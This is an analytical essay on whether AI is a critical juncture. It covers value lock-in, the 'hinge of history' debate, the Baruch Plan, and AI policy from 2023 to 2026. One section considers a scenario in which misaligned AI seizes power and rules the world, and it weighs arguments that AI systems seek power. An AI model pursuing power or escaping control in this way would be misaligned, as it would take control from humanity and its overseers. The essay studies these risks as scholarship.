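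Besides AGI-run institutions, he describes several other mechanisms for lock-in. Leaders might never die. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could choose the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that they design, so a dictator's subjects might sincerely approve of him. People could also edit their own minds to make a belief unshakeable. New inventions would stop upsetting the political order once there was little left to invent. In space, star systems may be so much easier to defend than to attack that the first owners keep them indefinitely.

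Some of these mechanisms are weak on their own. Finnveden and colleagues cite researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so immortality would help them little unless AI also prevented coups and invasions.

But lock-in may not need a world government. MacAskill points out that two rival states could sign a treaty and build their armies and police from AI systems that obey it. Each side would need to inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them, which nobody can yet do.

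His most important addition is "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, and so a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods. Those twenty periods total 200 years if each lasts ten years, but more than ten million years if the first lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before.

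A government therefore doesn't need a tiny risk of failure at the start, as long as the risk keeps falling. But the risk has to halve again and again, and no government has managed anything like that so far. The idea itself doesn't explain why the risk would fall, so the case for expecting it rests on the mechanisms above.

If the idea is right, the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. The framers of the American constitution might turn out to have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and writes their principles into institutions that AGI enforces.

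MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are. A fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, by only about 18 per cent. The estimate is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and it is more modest than talk of a decisive decade would suggest.

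Capoccia and Kelemen's criticalness score can help in judging how much the length of a legacy should count. The earlier example, in which the probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 and the path was 20 times as long as the juncture, scored about 0.99. If ten years of decisions had a result lasting a million years, the path would be 100,000 times as long as the juncture, but the score would rise only to about 3.8. If those decisions raised the probability only from 0.10 to 0.11, the score would be about 0.04 even with the longer path. A period with a million-year legacy is therefore critical only if decisions made in it change the odds substantially, and nobody knows how much decisions about AI change them.

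### The hinge of history

If one decade could settle the next million years, the people alive in it would be among the most influential who ever lived. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in human history in 1984, and wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", but he offered almost no argument for this view. MacAskill's 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* reported that people who care most about the very long-run future generally gave the idea a probability above 10 per cent.

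MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued that this was far too high. He defined a time's influence as how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly, without investing it first. The question matters to philanthropists because money that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the distant future should save unless the present offers exceptional opportunities.

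MacAskill began with the probability to assign to the claim that the present is unusually influential before looking at the evidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten takes evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three, and the case for the claim consists of informal arguments. When such arguments seem to prove that the present is the most important time ever, MacAskill thinks the reasoning is more likely to contain an error than the conclusion is to be true.

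People tend to overrate the importance of their own times. MacAskill's example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states, calling this "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si had a better case than the example suggests, because although the Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years after it unified China, emperors continued to rule there, with interruptions, until 1912.

MacAskill also argued that influence has tended to grow. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and werewolves, accepted slavery and torture, and could not have known how long humanity might last. That person would have done better to pass money on to the present than to spend it on shaping the future. Knowledge has improved since 1920 and since 1970, so people in later centuries will probably make better use of resources than people today.

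He found two considerations on the other side compelling. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can reach everyone, and economic growth is unusually fast and cannot continue for long on a historical scale. If the economy grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10 billion billion times its present output for every atom in the galaxy. Periods of fast growth are also when people are most likely to discover a decisive technology. He concluded that influence could easily peak in the next few millennia, but is probably not at its peak now.

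Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that the calculation assumes humanity survives, when Parfit's point was that it might not. If the number of people to come, N (in millions), is uncertain, the right prior is E(1/N), the average of 1/N over the possible futures. That can be vastly larger than 1/E(N), one divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, each person's chance of being among the million most influential is at least one in 77,000, about 13 trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

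The correction is sound, but it helps Parfit more than it helps those who expect lock-in, because the extra probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. If some set of values instead lasts for millions of years, N is still enormous.

Believers in lock-in answer instead that people today know they live early. Anyone who lives before a lock-in must live early, and MacAskill allowed that life on a single planet is strong evidence. The choice is then between this century and the next few dozen, so the odds against this one are no longer astronomical and ordinary evidence about AI can make a difference.

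Mogensen also doubted the argument from growing influence. MacAskill counted time spent persuading people to become altruists as investment, but seemed to count other lasting changes in values as direct spending, and gave no rule for distinguishing the two. A donor has to compare spending with investing at the same moment. If the returns to both have risen equally over the centuries, the trend is no reason to wait.

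MacAskill has since changed his mind about part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally testing two ways of thinking since 2017. One is to rely on broad historical trends and distrust any claim that the present is special, and the other is to work out in detail how particular developments will unfold. He found that the detailed approach had worked better for predicting covid-19, solar power and AI, though he admitted that the best professional forecasters did not share many of his views. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

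This makes an influential decade much more plausible than he thought in 2020, but it does not commit him to Parfit's claim. If the variance in the future's value falls by a third this century, two-thirds remain for later generations to affect, and some of them may have more influence than anyone alive now.

### Does competition leave a choice?

The narrow-window argument also depends on people in the transition being able to choose. Aguirre describes companies racing to automate human labour and governments that fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. If competition would force each of them to continue whatever its leaders wanted, replacing the leaders would change little. The period would then lack the contingency that Capoccia and Kelemen require. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that whoever takes the fewest precautions has an advantage in a race, which pushes more careful competitors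 to lower their own standards.

Aguirre replies that governments have limited dangerous technologies before and could enforce a cap on computing power because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. This shows that governments could stop, but they would still have to want to.

MacAskill suggests a smaller first step in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, an online post about how society might give itself time to reflect. The leading country could pause frontier AI development for a month without losing its lead, then decide whether to extend the pause. A reader objected that people who favour rapid development would see a short pause as the start of an endless one and oppose it from the outset. The proposal also depends on the size of the lead, since a country only a week ahead would lose its lead by pausing for a month.

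Even if nobody can stop a race, its winner may be uncertain, and MacAskill thinks it could matter for a very long time whether the United States or China wins. The outcome would be open in the way the defeat of the Spanish Armada was, since small advantages and luck might settle it rather than a government's deliberate decision. Most of the people affected would have had no say.

Competition could also undo lock-in later, because a society with fixed values might lose to rivals who adapt. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a dominant institution could prevent rivals from arising, and that AI systems with different ultimate goals might be equally good at gaining wealth and power, so values would give little advantage. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that ruled Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in*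 allows for this exception, and a billion years of lock-in would be long enough for its argument. Hanson also opposes MacAskill's wish for a central power strong enough to limit competition between values.

Lock-in is easiest to explain if the race to build AGI ends with one winner. MacAskill considers it likely that one country or alliance will become dominant, because accelerating growth could turn a small lead into a decisive one. But the intense competition that makes lock-in more likely also gives participants less freedom beforehand to decide what they are building.

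### If alignment fails, or nobody wants permanence

An institution cannot preserve its values through AI systems that do not share them. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only an easier version of alignment, because aligning human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could run slow and expensive checks. Companies in a race cannot run such checks. If they deploy AGI widely before anyone solves alignment, there may be no time to solve it. In that case, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule the world, which might also be a lasting outcome.

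That expectation depends on whether misaligned systems would seek power. The usual reason for thinking they would is that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that none of the leading defences of this claim establishes it in a form strong enough to support the conclusion that AI would disempower humanity. If he is right, failed alignment might leave the world with unreliable machines but no lock-in of any kind, though his criticism does not show that such machines would be safe.

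Even if AGI makes lock-in feasible, perhaps nobody will choose it. Finnveden and colleagues admit that almost no one might want to create an institution they could not change if they later changed their minds. MacAskill counters that rulers have a long history of crushing rival beliefs. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

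Such cases show that rulers often want to destroy their rivals' values, but not that they want to make their own permanent. The stronger reply is that lock-in does not require anyone to plan for it. A government that fears a coup or a new weapon has reason to secure itself for another ten years, and will probably have the same reason when those years are over.

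## Two test cases: the Baruch Plan and the AI policy surge of 2023

Anyone who calls the arrival of AI a critical juncture is judging early, because nothing governments have built for AI is old enough to be a lasting legacy. Political scientists writing about Latin America have already disagreed over how soon the concept can be used.

Every country in the region adopted free-market reforms between the debt crisis of 1982 and the early 1990s. Trying to show that the reforms were a critical juncture for party systems, the political scientist Kenneth Roberts argued in 2002 that they had made parties more alike, with weak ties to any social class and competition between individual politicians and their patronage networks. Within a few years, left-wing parties that mobilised poorer voters had won power in much of the region, so the outcome he had explained turned out to be transitional.

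Roberts (2017) writes in *Pitfalls and Opportunities* that his first draft traced the results to differences that existed before the crisis, but he later decided that it mattered more who carried out the reforms. In Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, conservatives carried them out and a large left-wing party opposed them. That party later won the votes of people who disliked the reforms' results. In Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia and Argentina, populist or centre-left parties imposed the reforms, so opponents had no established party to support and turned to protest and new movements.

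Boas (2017), in *Potential Mistakes, Plausible Options*, replied that even this version came too soon. The Colliers' incorporation periods began in 1921 on average, seventy years before their book, and he thinks they would have got the outcome wrong in most countries had they written in the 1940s or 1950s. He saw signs that Argentina and Venezuela might yet settle into a stable contest between populists and their opponents. In 2023 Argentina elected Javier Milei, an outsider who beat the candidates of both camps. Boas's guess has thus done no better than Roberts's first one, which rather supports his warning about judging too soon.

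He does not want researchers to wait seventy years. They can check early on whether a change was more than incremental, whether it took different forms in different countries, and whether another cause explains it. These checks can rule out a critical juncture but not confirm one.

### Uncertainty in The Times

Another answer is to drop the legacy from the definition. In *Experiments about institutions*, Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman (2024) proposed that a critical juncture is a moment of deep uncertainty about future institutions, which researchers can identify while it is happening. In *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this uncertainty by training a classifier, built on a large language model, to recognise it in newspaper text and running the classifier on 11.95 million articles from The Times of London.

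The archive spans 1800 to 2019, and the main analysis begins in 1900. The resulting index is high in some periods when no formal change followed, so it picks up near misses. It also signaled the First World War earlier than established indices of geopolitical and economic risk did.

Callen and colleagues care about beliefs because people who see a change coming act before it arrives. Nobody in Europe prepared for the Black Death. By contrast, they speculate, a landowner who watched English merchants grow richer and find allies in parliament could send a son to study law or learn banking, and might later resist the merchants less. AI is much more like the rise of the merchants than the plague, since companies, unions and governments have been bargaining for years over effects that mostly haven't appeared yet.

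They find that institutional uncertainty in the United States and Britain is "today" as high as it was in the early 1940s. They list advances in AI among the present-day sources of upheaval, along with climate change, threats to democracy and the changing balance of power. But the archive they describe stops three years before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether AI has added to the uncertainty.

The comparison may be unreliable. Norwegian SciTech News' *Increase in media coverage of crises* (2024) reports on a study by Stefan Geiß and colleagues, who identified more than 1,000 crises in 235 years of coverage in the same newspaper. According to ScienceBlog's *Study Reveals Sharp Rise in Crisis News Coverage Despite Stable Crisis Events*, the number of crises rose only modestly while coverage of them grew dramatically. A classifier that looks for uncertainty about institutions is less easily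 misled than a count of the word "crisis", but its results still depend on what journalists choose to write. Wartime readings may also be too low. A Keynes Fund project at Cambridge found that its own text-based index fell during the First World War, partly because of censorship. If censorship also lowered the readings for the early 1940s, less uncertainty would be enough to match them today.

People at the time are also poor judges of what will matter. Risi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Predicting history*, using American diplomatic cables from the 1970s. Their models found some of the documents that historians later valued, but missed many others and flagged many that turned out to be unimportant.

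Newspapers may still describe an outcome as uncertain after it has been settled in secret. In 1946 the press could treat the control of atomic weapons as an open question, although Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945.

### The plan for the atom

In January 1946 the American government asked Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. He turned to a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the panel's ideas. The Acheson–Lilienthal report came out in March.

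The panel thought that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to prove that nobody was diverting material from legitimate uses to a bomb. The report instead proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to national governments. The report set out no punishments, but a country that opened its own mine or seized a plant would immediately reveal the violation, and the others would have time to respond before it could build a bomb.

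President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June. Baruch kept the international authority, but he preferred looser forms of control over the mines and relied more on inspection. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

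Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any bombs. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which never agreed to it and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

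### Could Stalin have accepted?

Some historians put much of the blame on Washington. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), stresses American officials' faith that their monopoly would last, which gave them little reason to compromise. Acheson himself thought that the demand for punishment was almost certain to put off the Soviet government and added nothing, since a great power that broke the treaty would face the threat of war with or without a veto. The United States also exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks.

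David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, suggests that a milder American offer would probably have failed. Stalin saw the American monopoly as a threat to the balance of power and wanted a bomb of his own. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was ready to take the risks that the other required.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode with AI in mind in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes to control a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that this support may be shallow or cynical. An American official who expected a Soviet refusal could back the Baruch Plan without expecting to have to carry it out. They also found that secrecy probably did harm, and that the policy came more from muddling through than from grand strategy.

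The evidence favours Holloway and Bernstein. Americans had a real choice between Lilienthal's version and Baruch's, and a different choice might have made the quarrel less bitter. But either version needed Stalin's agreement, and he would have had to open his country to foreign managers and give up a programme he had just begun. Hiroshima had loosened the constraints on what diplomats could propose, but it had not given both governments a reason to agree. International ownership of atomic energy was therefore probably never close enough to adoption to count as a near miss.

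Weaker institutions came later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, when five countries already had the bomb. Under the treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the agency inspect nuclear plants that they continue to own. Lilienthal's panel had called this arrangement inadequate, and Iraq later confirmed some of the panel's fears by running a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. Still, nearly every country has joined the treaty. The failure of the Baruch Plan did not prevent all later agreement, but by then countries had already built thousands of warheads.

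### Uranium and chips

The nuclear comparison returned after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA. That October, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The consortium is closer to Lilienthal's authority, because it would do the dangerous work itself instead of inspecting the work of others. A campaign group now calls itself the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI.

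AI is harder to control than uranium for several reasons. A bomb needs material that must be mined and enriched in large plants, and using it once destroys it. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them at almost no cost. The closest equivalent of uranium is the specialised chip, which Aguirre's proposed cap relies on. But better methods let developers do more with the same chips, while the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs changes much less. Private companies also own most advanced AI and earn money from it, whereas in 1946 a single government owned all the bombs.

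The political obstacle has changed less. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Stalin objected to inspectors for much the same reason. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

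### From ChatGPT to the AI Act

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the leading laboratories did not pause. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

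On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks. In December, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act.

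Political scientists often explain such bursts with John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, which opens when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and political will come together. ChatGPT made the problem visible everywhere at once, but the available proposals differed greatly. A year earlier, Stix (2021) had argued in *Foundations for the Future* that governments facing unexpected change tend to use existing institutions and legal texts because this is quicker than creating new ones. She expected AI institutions founded in the next few years to be especially important because they would be hard to change and would constrain or speed up later policy.

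Europe fits her account well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, with its bans and risk categories already in place. The Act would probably have passed without ChatGPT, but this is less clear for its rules on general-purpose models. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, writes that the popularity of generative AI largely caught the EU's many specialists by surprise, and that they then adapted the draft in a hurry. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed letting the makers of these models regulate themselves. Their proposal failed, and the final text gives the makers binding duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. Three large governments supported the alternative weeks before the decision, which is evidence that the outcome was open. The Baruch Plan case lacks evidence of this kind.

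### What remained in late 2026

The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Schiff expects major changes to be harder now that it is law. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed changing its timetable, postponing the rules for high-risk systems by more than a year from August 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute Europe's retreat to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. The rules for general-purpose models are still the best candidate for a legacy of the 2023 policy surge, but they are only a few years old.

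President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued, so it fails Collier and Munck's legacy rule outright. It was easy to revoke because a president can cancel an executive order without asking Congress. In June 2026, the Trump administration issued its own order for a voluntary framework. According to *AI Tech Brief AI's Economic Reckoning*, the industry finds the framework helpful but too thin to serve as a system of regulation.

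The institutes that Britain and the United States set up around the Bletchley summit have lasted better. Both survived a change of governing party but dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, credits the American center with more than forty evaluations. In Thelen's terms, the changes look like conversion, with governments keeping the staff and the tests but using them for a purpose that suits new leaders. The institutes have little power to compel anyone, which may have helped them survive.

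The strictest American rules came from the states, after the surge had passed. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within fifteen days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for reporting. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

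An observer at the end of 2023 would probably have picked Biden's order as the main American result and given little thought to Illinois. Boas warned against this mistake, and Roberts had found that some of the most important changes in Latin America came in the aftermath. The state laws may not be the final result either. Each new law makes the next similar one easier for companies to accept, but also gives them more reason to ask Congress for a single weaker rule. Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

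By Boas's early tests, the surge still qualifies as a possible critical juncture. The EU passed a binding law, the United States issued an executive order and later withdrew it, and Britain founded an institute and put off legislation. But much of this variation follows from what each already had in place, above all the EU's draft law. So far, there is little evidence that choices made in 2023 decided the result, except in the rules for general-purpose models.

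### Does agreement need a disaster?

None of this activity produced a binding agreement that includes both the United States and China. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits would help. They argue that rapid global progress may become possible only when inaction does too much harm to governments and companies, perhaps after AI failures freeze financial markets or an autonomous weapon sets off a conflict. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who could otherwise block them.

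Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital requirements for banks. They treat the disjointed response to covid-19 as a warning. Crises produced better rules where institutions, experts and monitoring already existed. After Chernobyl, governments used the IAEA, then 29 years old, to negotiate and agree on two conventions within five months. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, give AI institutes formal emergency powers and set up direct lines between rival capitals.

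This is sensible advice, but the Baruch Plan does not fit the theory behind it well. Few events have shown the danger of a technology as clearly as Hiroshima did, and the great powers still failed to agree. The bombing made the weapon more frightening but also more desirable, whereas the Chernobyl meltdown showed governments nothing they would want to use. An AI disaster could have the same effect as Hiroshima if it showed that one country's systems could disable another's army or banks.

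Diplomats have begun to act before a crisis. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the agreement promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. An alert system is the sort of measure Chatham House wants in place before a crisis. But the United States and China, which both signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Paris Call.

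A narrower agreement between the United States and China may be easier. Saunders quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on plans for a protocol with China to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The Non-Proliferation Treaty rested on a similar shared interest, because Washington and Moscow, though rivals, both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. But Chinese companies release the weights of many strong models for anyone to download, and a protocol can't recall copies that people already have.
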